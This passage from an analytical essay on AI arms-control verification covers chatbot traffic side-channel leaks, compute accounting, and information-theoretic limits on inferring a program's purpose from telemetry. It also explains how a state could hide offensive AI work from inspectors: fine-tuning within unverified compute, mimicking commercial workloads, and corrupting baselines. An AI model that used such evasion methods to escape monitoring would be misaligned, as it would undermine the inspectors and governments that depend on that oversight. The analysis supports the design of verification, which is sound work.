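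The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their target and used a language model to write 100 versions of the question. They asked each of 28 commercial models every version 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They trained classifiers on the recordings of 80 versions and tested them on the other 20. The score combines how many of the target conversations a classifier finds with how often the ones it flags are right, and a perfect score is 100 percent. The best score for each model ranged from 71 percent for one of Amazon's to 100 percent, after rounding, for one from the French company Mistral.

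McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those, the eavesdropper could find half.

The absence of false alarms is the least certain part of this result. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that finds a fifth of its targets makes an average of 0.2 correct identifications per 10,000 conversations. If it also raised one false alarm per 10,000, only one alarm in six would be right. An experiment with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions could easily miss an error that rare. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, describes the precision figures as projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.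 But a patient eavesdropper could collect more examples than the researchers did, and in a larger experiment with one of the models, scores kept rising with more data.

The researchers tested three countermeasures:

- Adding random text to each packet, to hide the length of the tokens, lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.
- Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent.
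- Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent, and this method typically doubles or triples the traffic.

These figures are for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that was unusually hard to protect. Sending tokens in groups protected most of the other models tested much more effectively. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had introduced protections by the time of the announcement, and Microsoft considered the remaining risk on its cloud service too small to matter in practice. None of the countermeasures removed the leak completely.

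Leaks can also come from the hardware. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports that electromagnetic emissions from a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, can reveal sensitive information about what the model is processing. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks that recovered the design of AI models and reconstructed users' text. The text came from models that send each token to only some of their parts, called experts. In such a model, the words "goalkeeper" and "firewall" may well activate different parts of the hardware, so the sports example holds less strictly than for a model that uses all its parameters every time.

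Physical signals can therefore sometimes reveal content, but it is less clear whether inspectors could use such leaks on a rival's research program. To train their classifiers, McDonald and Bar Or put more than 20,000 questions to each chatbot, and a state is unlikely to give foreign inspectors that much access to an unreleased model. A server in a data center may also work on many requests at once, which mixes their signals. And the inspectors of States A, B and C get only hourly figures, while this attack depends on the size and timing of individual packets. Finer measurements might reveal more, if the inspected state allowed them.

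### What a leaked topic would show

Even if the instruments did reveal the subject of every job, inspectors would still have to guess its purpose. One question in McDonald and Bar Or's experiment, for example, asked whether money laundering is ever legal. An eavesdropper who correctly identified that topic would not know whether the person asking was a criminal, a bank employee, a law student or a novelist.

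Knowing the subject would still give the inspectors in the three-state example useful evidence, though not proof. If State A's agents were working on a shopping assistant while B's and C's were studying security flaws, the inspectors could pick out A's record. They would then have to guess only which of the other two records was B's and which was C's, so their chance of matching all three correctly would rise from one in six to one in two.

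The leaked topic would not separate B from C, though, because states have reason to study security flaws whether they want to protect networks or attack them. The inspectors would also lose their advantage in identifying A if the product it hoped to sell was security software. Of the four senses of purpose, a leaked topic is a clue to the objective and sometimes a weaker clue to the use. It reveals little about the sponsor or the leaders' intentions.

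Even a program that could read every word could judge the subject more easily than the use. Scher and Thiergart consider filters that would check a model's inputs and outputs for content banned by a treaty. They expect a ban on anything about cybersecurity to be easier to enforce than a ban on anything "used for offensive cyber operations", which would need a more sophisticated filter. But the broader ban would also stop State B from using the model to repair its own networks.

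## What a compute budget shows about a research program

Workload classification labels one job at a time, while compute accounting adds up the compute that all the jobs use. The totals might show something about a program's purpose that no single job does, just as a year of bank statements shows more about a household than one receipt.

### From a register to a remainder

The procedure starts with a register of chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that states report the location, specifications and unique identifiers of their most advanced AI chips to an international organization, and also report the machines that make such chips. A register limited to the best-known AI companies would miss much of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the five developers with the most compute probably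 had access to less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Inspectors would also have to look for unregistered chips, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explores how well they could do this by accounting for the electricity on a national grid.

Operators then log each job. Cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data for commercial reasons, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. For training runs, Scher and Thiergart propose that operators store everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training.

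Inspectors check the log by redoing short stretches of declared training runs and seeing whether the results match what the operator recorded. They would have to do this in a data center that both states trust not to leak the model, which would be hard to build. Inspectors enforcing a limit on large training runs can skip this check for any group of chips whose connections are too slow for such a run, and can exclude its hours without finding out what the chips were doing.

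In the last step, inspectors subtract the verified chip time from the total, and the operator argues that too little remains for a violation.

### The sum for States A, B and C

Each of the three states has 100,000 chips running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The share of that speed that a workload actually achieves is called its utilization. At 40 percent utilization, each state's total is:

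100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is a fifth of the 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations given earlier for the same chips, because that figure is based on peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

Suppose the inspectors verify 95 percent of the work. The other 5 percent is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the whole 90 days. Since all three states are honest, this remainder is work that the inspectors had no time or means to check.

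Whether the remainder is small enough depends on the rule. A US executive order temporarily required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The remainder is 15 percent of that, so inspectors could rule out a hidden run of that size. But the remainder could include a run that breaks a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4o, one of its main models of 2024. Inspectors would have to verify about 97 percent of the work to get the remainder below 10²⁵ FLOP, and 99.7 percent to get it below 10²⁴.

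A remainder too small for a forbidden training run can still support a lot of inference. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or about two per parameter. Inference tends to have lower utilization than training, but even at 10 percent utilization, 10.8 million chip-hours would be enough to process nearly 5 trillion tokens, the equivalent of tens of millions of novels. An agreement meant to limit what agents do, and not only the size of training runs, would need to keep the remainder much smaller.

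### Why the subtraction is difficult

The register counts chip-hours, but a declared training run is measured in arithmetic operations. Inspectors need to know the chips' utilization to convert one into the other, and Baker and colleagues note that it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

Suppose State A declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. If inspectors assumed 30 percent, they would allow 94 million chip-hours, and a dishonest state could use the extra 24 million for undeclared work. If they assumed 50 percent, they would allow only 56 million, and State A would have to explain 14 million chip-hours that it had used for the declared run. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume high utilization, which makes hiding work harder but raises more false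 alarms. They suggest that inspectors could help honest operators run their chips more efficiently, though this would mean giving technical help to a rival.

During training, chips also recalculate some intermediate results, which takes extra arithmetic but saves memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations are legitimate, but an inspector who sees only the totals can't distinguish them from a second, undeclared job.

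Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from power readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these readings alone only weakly limit hidden computation, and that even with re-running and other restrictions, up to 5.9 percent of a machine's declared capacity could go unnoticed. The 5 percent remainder in the example is therefore not unusually large.

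### What "explained" means

In the paper on grid monitoring, arms-control inspectors have two things to establish. They have to account for every chip that could train a model (completeness) and confirm that the use of those chips matches the declaration (correctness). A state can pass both tests without revealing what it wants the results for. It could declare that the work is for commercial products, but re-running a job would confirm only that the chips did the arithmetic.

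Even if the inspectors verified all 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, State C's search for ways into foreign networks would be part of the verified total. The subtraction shows only how much undeclared work a state could have done, so a rival worried about purpose also has to worry about the declared work.

Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules a verification system might check. They suggest writing such a rule as a limit on data, for instance on training with weapons data, and warn that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A model that small could easily fit into the unexplained 5 percent, or into its margin of error.

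### How AI companies divide their compute

If purpose affects how a program divides its compute, inspectors might learn to recognize a commercial budget by studying companies. Few companies publish their compute budgets, but several have disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate them.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The estimates are 9.6 percent for OpenAI, and 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that spend far less than OpenAI. All three companies spent most of the money on other work, such as experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that they never released.

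MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. They divided the FLOP each run needed by the chip's speed and likely utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. They assumed a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could cost between $12 million and $56 million. To see how these uncertainties combine, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values.

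The results have wide error bars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations.

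The division between R&D and serving customers varies even more:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

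The Chinese figures come from the companies' own financial documents. The others are less certain. For OpenAI's 2024 figures, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors that September, which included projections for the rest of the year. It also had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading some of its research costs over. For Anthropic, Epoch AI took the R&D figure from a press report and worked out the inference figure from a reported profit margin.

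The 2025 estimate for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which describes the split as roughly even but gives no error range. The company's total compute is better documented. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million.

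Anthropic has since released newer totals. It filed a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Sacra notes that this covers more than serving customers, so the total alone doesn't show how much went to research.

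These companies all sell AI, yet the R&D share of their compute ranges from about half to 95 percent. An inspector who saw Z.ai's budget without the name might conclude that its owner had almost no interest in customers. To recognize a commercial budget, inspectors would also need to compare it with the budgets of defensive and offensive programs, which governments are unlikely to publish.

### Internal inference as a sign of automation

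A budget may be a better guide to how a program does its research than to the program's purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over the work of developing AI. One is to measure how a developer divides its compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and inference for customers. If research agents take over work from people, internal inference should grow faster than inference for customers.

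The comparison with customers matters because a growing company uses more of everything. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips to run its own agents and 30,000 to serve customers. If both numbers double in a year, the ratio is still one to three, and growth is enough to explain the increase. If agents and customers each use 60,000 chips a year later, the ratio has risen to one to one, and the developer has probably handed much more of its research to AI.

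The ratio can rise for other reasons. If two-thirds of the customers left, the developer would have 10,000 chips on each side, and the ratio would be one to one without any new automation. Chan and colleagues warn that market conditions and investors' demands affect how compute is divided, and that a more efficient model needs less compute for the same work. Companies may also categorize their jobs differently, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

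To reduce such ambiguities, Chan and colleagues suggest combining several measures. Another of their metrics is the share of R&D spending that goes to compute rather than salaries or other costs. If this share rises along with internal inference, automation becomes a more likely explanation. However, companies would collect most of this data themselves and might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. Compute accounting would help because inspectors would have a log they had checked.

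In the three-state example, suppose each state spends 10 percent of its chip time on large training runs, 40 percent on small experiments and 50 percent on research agents, and none has customers yet. Inspectors using the metric would correctly conclude that all three programs are highly automated. They could not use it to tell which records belong to which state, because State C's agents need chips to write code and read results just as State A's do.

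State A wants customers eventually, and once it had something to sell, serving them would produce inference that a purely military program might not have. That could be a useful clue, but "external" inference would also include work for any other user outside the developer. If State C's developer supplied its model to a separate intelligence agency, the agency's requests would be counted with those of paying customers. So would requests from the power companies State B's developer was trying to protect, if it supplied its model to them.

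A commercial developer might also plan for heavy internal use of AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A rival government that saw Anthropic's internal inference rise would learn that the plan was working, but a military program could produce the same rise.

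### What a budget does reveal

Compute accounting still gives a rival information it would badly want. The total limits what a program can have done. A program that used a total of 10²⁴ FLOP can't have completed a training run of 10²⁵. The total also lets the rival compare the program with commercial training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, so each of the three states has a program about the size of one commercial training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price, each program would cost $432 million.

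Inspectors could also use a dated log to see how often a state starts a large run, how long it experiments beforehand and how quickly it adds chips. Contracts can show how much growth an organization expects. Anthropic's commitments for the coming years total at least $542 billion, according to Forlini. A government that knew a rival had made a similar commitment could better estimate how long it had to respond.

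A sudden move away from customers might be the most alarming change a compute budget could show. Suppose a company that normally uses half its chips for customers switches nearly all of them to internal work within a week. It would be giving up revenue, possibly more than $100 million a day for a company with Anthropic's second-quarter sales, so someone must have decided that the internal work was worth more. A government might have taken over the chips, but the company might also be rushing to finish a product before a competitor, or its agents might have become so good at research that using the agents internally was more profitable than renting them out.

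A shift at a single site may have an even simpler explanation. Forlini reports that Anthropic has software that assigns workloads to different types of chips across several cloud providers. If such software moved customers' requests to another provider, inspectors at the first site would no longer see those requests, even though the company was still serving every customer. They would need accounts from every site to rule this out. Even then, the shift would give them a reason to ask questions, and they would have to look outside the budget for answers.

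Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. Inspectors who compare budgets every 90 days could learn of a shift nearly three months after it began, when the researchers might already have the results they wanted.

### The same compute achieves more each year

A rival cares more about what an AI can do than about how much compute it took, and the connection between the two changes over time because researchers keep finding ways to train and run models with fewer operations. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test. If the same score takes half as much compute as it did a year earlier, efficiency has doubled.

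Suppose, for simplicity, that efficiency doubles every year. After one year, the unexplained 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what 3 × 10²⁵ does now. After a little more than four years, it would achieve 20 times as much as it does now, matching the entire program today. Inspectors would still be verifying 95 percent of the work, so their reports would look just as reassuring.

Automated research could speed up gains in efficiency, because the agents are partly meant to find more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues expect that large, sustained gains would be one sign that automation is speeding up such discoveries. A state could therefore keep the same number of chips, divide them in the same way and still make rapid progress that a compute budget would not show.

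Inspectors could correct for the trend by lowering the limits each year, but the right correction is hard to find because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

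A state can also save compute by learning from others. Leading developers have to try many ideas that fail, and a follower who knows which ones worked can skip much of that work, according to Denain and Wu. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Denain and Wu thought that learning from others in these ways might explain MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final runs, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to tell. If two states have equal budgets and only one has copied a leading model, their AI systems could differ greatly in ability.

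Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on compute is likely to work indefinitely, partly because chips are becoming faster and more numerous. They think verification could focus on the most capable systems, giving others time to understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. If this preparation took longer than expected, states could slow the spread by restricting chip production and perhaps the largest experiments, at considerable cost. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, in part because new methods allow scattered sites to train a model together.

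To keep the limits up to date, inspectors would have to find out how efficient the state's own methods had become. They could test its models or read its training code, but states may accept compute accounting only because it would let them keep both secret.

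## The argument that one workload fits many purposes

Neither labels for individual jobs nor a complete compute budget let the inspectors match the three records to States A, B and C. It might seem that they only need finer instruments or more careful bookkeeping. An argument with four premises suggests that these would not help much:

1. Inspectors see telemetry, which depends on the workload.
2. General AI research needs much the same workloads for economic, defensive and offensive ends.
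3. The work that differs, such as adapting a model to one use, is small and comes late.
4. A state with something to hide can cheaply copy the pattern of an innocent program.

If all four premises are true, the compute counts barely change the odds between the three purposes. This is a claim about probabilities, so one careless state that reveals its purpose would not refute it. But the argument would be much weaker if any premise were badly wrong, and there is a serious objection to each.

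### What supports the premises

Premise 1 follows from how the instruments work. A power meter measures the electricity the chips draw, so State C's aim can affect the reading only by changing which jobs its researchers run.

Premise 2 is plausible because much of a general research program is meant to make AI better at everything. Researchers compare training methods, look for cheaper ways to run models, and try to keep agents from losing track of long tasks. An agent that can work alone for a week is as useful for preparing company accounts as for exploring a foreign network. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) makes the same point about long-term planning, which helps with military strategy and many business tasks.

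Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, rates how easily an observer could tell civilian from military uses at each stage of AI development. The rating is low for training data, very low for algorithms, low to medium for compute and high for the hardware that a finished system controls. Compute rates slightly higher than data partly because armies in the field need durable, reliable chips more than fast ones. This difference doesn't help an inspector in a data center, where military researchers could use the same chips as everyone else. Hickey expects civilian and military models to be especially similar in scientific and engineering research.

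Premise 3 depends on how developers specialize a model. They first pre-train it on a very large and general collection of data. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection chosen for a particular use. Hickey says that fine-tuning is considerably cheaper than pre-training and needs much less data, so turning a civilian model into a military one could be inexpensive.

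The size of the gap depends mainly on the number of tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The table applies this to a model with 405 billion parameters, using the 40 percent utilization from the three-state example. The token counts are illustrative.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general data | 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7 days |
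| Fine-tuning on network attacks | 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1 minute |

In practice, a state would probably do the fine-tuning on about 70 chips over a day. Fine-tuning on a hundred times as much data would still take only 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. In the three-state example, about 6,000 fine-tuning jobs of the size in the table would fit within the 5 percent of work that inspectors left unverified. Other methods need less compute. Gargiulo and Kulp describe low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small fraction of the parameters and is generally much faster than full fine-tuning.

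These figures would be too low for an agent that learns by trial and error, for example by making millions of practice attacks on simulated networks. Premise 3 is weaker if an offensive program needs a lot of such practice. But specialization can't start until there is a model to specialize. In a 90-day program, it might take up the last week or begin after the inspectors have left.

Premise 4 does not require anyone to lie. State C could run experiments of the usual sizes in the usual proportions and record them all truthfully. The three-state example rules out hidden chips and false logs, but a state can still choose jobs that look ordinary.

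### A ceiling on what telemetry can reveal

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, gives a more exact version of premise 1. Let P be the program's purpose, W its workload and T the telemetry. Purpose influences the workload, which in turn influences the telemetry:

P → W → T

If purpose affects the telemetry only through the workload, then:

I(P;T) ≤ I(P;W)

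I(P;T) is the mutual information between purpose and telemetry, which is the average amount by which the telemetry reduces an observer's uncertainty about the purpose. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An observer who considers all three purposes equally likely starts with about 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

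Telemetry can't reveal more about a program's purpose than the workload itself does, and instruments lose some of the workload's information. Similarly, if you know about a letter only from a friend who read it, you can't learn more about the writer's motives than you could by reading the letter yourself, and your friend may forget some of it.

The proof takes only a few lines. Mathematicians can split the information that W and T together give about P in two ways:

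I(P;W) + I(P;T|W) = I(P;T) + I(P;W|T)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows the workload learns nothing more about the purpose from the telemetry, so I(P;T|W) is zero. The last term can't be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so I(P;T) can't exceed I(P;W).

This result, called the data processing inequality, applies to any instrument, however precise, and to any analysis of the readings, including analysis by an AI system. It limits the information that the readings can give about purpose to at most I(P;W), but it doesn't determine how large I(P;W) is. If every offensive program ran a kind of job that no other program needed, I(P;W) would be large and a good sensor might identify State C within a day. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are reasons to think that I(P;W) is small.

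The ceiling also depends on how much detail W includes. If W includes every word that an agent reads, the workload may reveal a lot about the purpose. The experiments on encrypted chatbot traffic showed that some content can leak. If inspectors have only hourly figures, W includes little more than the type, size and timing of the jobs.

Finally, the inequality applies only to evidence that comes through the workload. It doesn't limit what an inspector can learn about the program in other ways, such as by seeing soldiers at the gate.

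### A surge and a move

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change an observer's mind about a program's purpose. For each of the three purposes, the observer multiplies the prior probability (the probability before the observation) by how likely the observation would be if the program had that purpose. The observer then divides each product by the sum of all three to get the new probabilities.

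Imagine that inspectors see a surge in internal inference. They might put the chance of such a surge at 0.50 for an economic program, 0.45 for a defensive one and 0.50 for an offensive one. If they began with equal priors of one-third, these cancel out, and the new probability of an offensive end is:

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

The inspectors might instead learn that the program has moved to a classified site. Companies rarely do this, so the inspectors might put the chance of such a move at 0.02 for an economic program and 0.60 for each of the others. These probabilities are illustrative, and the results do not total exactly 100 percent because of rounding.

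| End | Before | Chance of a surge | After a surge | Chance of a move | After a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 33% | 0.50 | 34% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Defensive | 33% | 0.45 | 31% | 0.60 | 49% |
| Offensive | 33% | 0.50 | 34% | 0.60 | 49% |

The inspectors learn almost nothing about the program's purpose from seeing the surge. It is only about 1.1 times as probable under an offensive purpose as under a defensive one (a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.45). It is equally probable under an offensive and an economic purpose, so it cannot distinguish between those two. On average, checking whether a surge has occurred provides about 0.0016 bits of information about the purpose, a thousandth of what the inspectors need.

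The move is much more informative, at about 0.28 bits. It makes an economic purpose very unlikely but leaves defense and offense equally likely. Hickey argues that an observer must establish whether a capability is civilian or military before asking whether it is offensive or defensive, and considers the first question easier. In this example, the inspectors have answered the first question but learned nothing about the second.

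Rival governments rarely start with equal priors. Suppose a trusting government starts at 60 percent economic, 30 percent defensive and 10 percent offensive, while a suspicious one starts at 20, 20 and 60 percent. After the move, the trusting government would put the probability of a defensive purpose at 71 percent, and the suspicious one would put the probability of an offensive purpose at 74 percent. They would now agree that the program was military, but they would still disagree about whether to fear it, because the move would not change the trusting government's three-to-one odds in favor of defense or the suspicious government's three-to-one odds in favor of offense.

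The more useful of the two observations, a move to a classified site, has little to do with compute accounting. A surge in inference shows up in telemetry, but the signs of a classified site are guards, fences and staff with security clearances. Inspectors who knew only how many chips were running and what type of work the chips did could miss the move, as they could have when Venado joined a classified network.

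### Fifty weak signals

A ratio of 1.1 is small, but it is not 1. An inspector could object that premise 1 allows telemetry to contain some information about purpose and that many weak signals could add up. An offensive program might run slightly more short jobs than a commercial one, test its agents at different hours or prefer smaller models. If an inspector found fifty independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of an offensive end, they would multiply to:

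1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

An inspector who began with even odds between an offensive and an economic end would then be 99 percent sure of the offensive one.

This calculation assumes that all fifty signals point the same way, which is unlikely. If each signal appears in 55 percent of offensive programs and 50 percent of economic ones, its presence has a ratio of 0.55 ÷ 0.50, or 1.1. Its absence has a ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9, which makes an offensive purpose less likely. In a typical offensive program, 27 or 28 of the fifty signals would appear, and the combined ratio would be only about 1.3. That would raise the inspector's confidence from 50 to 56 percent. Reaching a combined ratio of 117 would typically take about 950 independent signals of this strength.

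The inspectors have 2,160 hourly readings of each quantity over 90 days, but these are far from independent. Power use at three o'clock is usually close to power use at two o'clock, and power, temperature and network traffic all rise when a large training run begins. If all fifty signals came from three decisions by the program's managers, they would count as only about three independent signals. Even if all three supported the same conclusion, the combined ratio would be 1.1³, or about 1.33, which would raise the inspectors' confidence to 57 percent.

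Inspectors would also struggle to establish that a ratio was 1.1. Rahman and Tajdari could label their records because they had run every workload themselves. To measure the effect of purpose, inspectors would need similar records from many research programs whose purposes they already knew, and governments with offensive programs are unlikely to volunteer them. If the true ratio were 1.0 and inspectors mistakenly used 1.1, every new signal would make them more confident for no reason.

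States can also alter weak signals. If State C learned that inspectors were suspicious of short jobs at night, it could run them in the morning or combine them into longer ones. Small differences are usually the easiest to remove, so the method would work best on programs that nobody was trying to disguise.

### Programs with an unusual workload

The objection to premise 2 is that many military programs don't do general research. A program that simulates warheads or trains software to steer a drone may use its chips very differently from one that develops office assistants. Kimpson cites several studies that identified supercomputer workloads from power use. Hickey notes that drones need models suited to navigation and small enough to run on board, because a delay in communicating with a distant data center could be a problem.

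This is a good objection to any claim that all AI work looks alike. An inspector who knew what a drone program's training runs usually looked like might well recognize one. But companies that deliver parcels by drone need navigation too, so an inspector might identify the application from an unusual workload and still not know its purpose. The power studies that Kimpson cites also assume an operator who isn't trying to hide anything.

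Inspectors would also need a record of what normal work looks like. Kimpson's system depends on such a record, which an operator could corrupt by secretly running training while inspectors were recording permitted work. The system could then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on permitted work. Recognizing a normal economic program would be harder still, because its normal work already includes training, inference and constant new experiments.

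Premise 2 should therefore be limited to general research, as its wording suggests. It still covers the programs that rivals fear most, because a state that finds a much better way to train models can use it for drones, network attacks and anything else it chooses, rather than gaining only a better drone pilot.

### Making uses easier to tell apart

Premise 3 describes how developers work today, but governments could agree to work differently. If they kept military and civilian development separate from the beginning, the two would differ more, and from an earlier stage. Hickey proposes several ways to make uses easier to tell apart, including more specialized military models, bans on particular abilities such as self-replication, and limits on the weapons that AI may control.

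A capability with only one use can be reassuring. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done badly against longer-range ones. Vladimir Putin supported a plan to deploy it in 2009 because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. The United States could therefore show that it was worried about Iran without threatening Russia. A general AI model is a poor way to send such a message because its owner can use it for many things.

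Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, list four attributes that determine how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Most of them are unfavorable for automated AI research:

| Attribute | When it helps an observer | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Warships differ from merchant ships in size, shape and material | The chips and buildings can be the same |
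| Development pathway | Some weapons need their own design and production process | Mostly shared until specialization |
| Deployment pattern | In the 1970s, civilian space-launch centers looked very different from underground missile silos | May differ, but only after the research has produced something to deploy |
| Speed of conversion | Refitting a factory can take long enough for others to notice | An owner can copy a model and fine-tune it quickly |

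A treaty could try to change the second row by requiring states to do all military AI development at separate, declared sites. An honest state would comply, and its civilian sites would then deserve more trust. But a dishonest state could fine-tune a civilian model at a secret site, or at a civilian site within the unexplained 5 percent. The rule would be easiest to break during fine-tuning, the stage where military work needs the least compute.

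States would also have to give up some of the benefits of general models. Hickey acknowledges that developers are training increasingly general models, and concludes that limits on weapons are more practical than limits on models. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors could count the missiles, check their serial numbers and watch their destruction. Hickey warns that confirming which AI model a weapon uses would be harder, because the owner can easily change the software.

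Another proposal is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", modeled on an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. Under the digital version, states would test each other's models. Such tests might show that a model was good at breaking into networks, which compute accounting can't show. Like the limits on weapons, the tests would make uses easier to distinguish only because they would give inspectors something other than telemetry to examine.

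### The price of copying

Disguising something often makes it work worse, which is a problem for premise 4. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a navy could once make a metal warship look like a merchant ship, but only with substantial changes that degraded its performance. Given the slowdowns Gargiulo and Kulp found for disguised training, 90 days of training would take between 125 and 290 days, and a state in a race might not be willing to wait that long.

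Gargiulo and Kulp measured the overhead of disguising one type of workload as another, but a state that wants to hide its purpose doesn't need to disguise its workload, because commercial developers openly train models too. State C can train at full speed, declare all of the work as training, and let the inspectors confirm that the declaration is accurate.

State C would have to pay only to remove the remaining differences. For example, commercial programs might spend 10 percent of their chip time on large training runs, while State C would prefer to spend 5 percent and give the rest to its agents. State C could match the commercial pattern by running unnecessary training on 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for all 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this would waste $21.6 million, or 5 percent of the program's cost. The real cost would probably be lower, because State C could choose training runs that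 were at least somewhat useful.

Imitating a company with customers would cost much more. If such a company used half its chips to serve the public and State C filled the same share with fake requests, State C would waste $216 million and lose half of its research capacity. The inspectors might also notice that the requests didn't rise and fall with the working day, although State C could vary them to match.

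A state with this problem could avoid most of the cost by finding real customers. Their payments would support the program, and the inference would be genuine. The same company could still use its remaining chips for offensive research or supply its models to an intelligence agency. Premise 4 therefore holds well for research programs that do not yet have customers, like the three in the example, and less well for a purely military program disguised as an established business. The premise hardly matters for a program that serves both customers and the military, because such a program has no need for imitation.

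### Why uranium accounting works better

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since uranium can be used in a power station or a bomb. They still provide useful assurance by measuring material and checking records, so perhaps the same approach should work for compute.

One important difference between uranium and compute is that uranium has grades. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (form of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that percentage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states keep their nuclear commitments, classifies uranium above 20 percent as direct-use material and uranium below 20 percent as indirect-use material, which would need further processing before anyone could make a weapon from it.

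The agency also estimates how much material a state would need for a first bomb and how long it would take to turn different materials into metal parts for one:

| Material | Amount that might be enough for a bomb | Time to make the metal parts |
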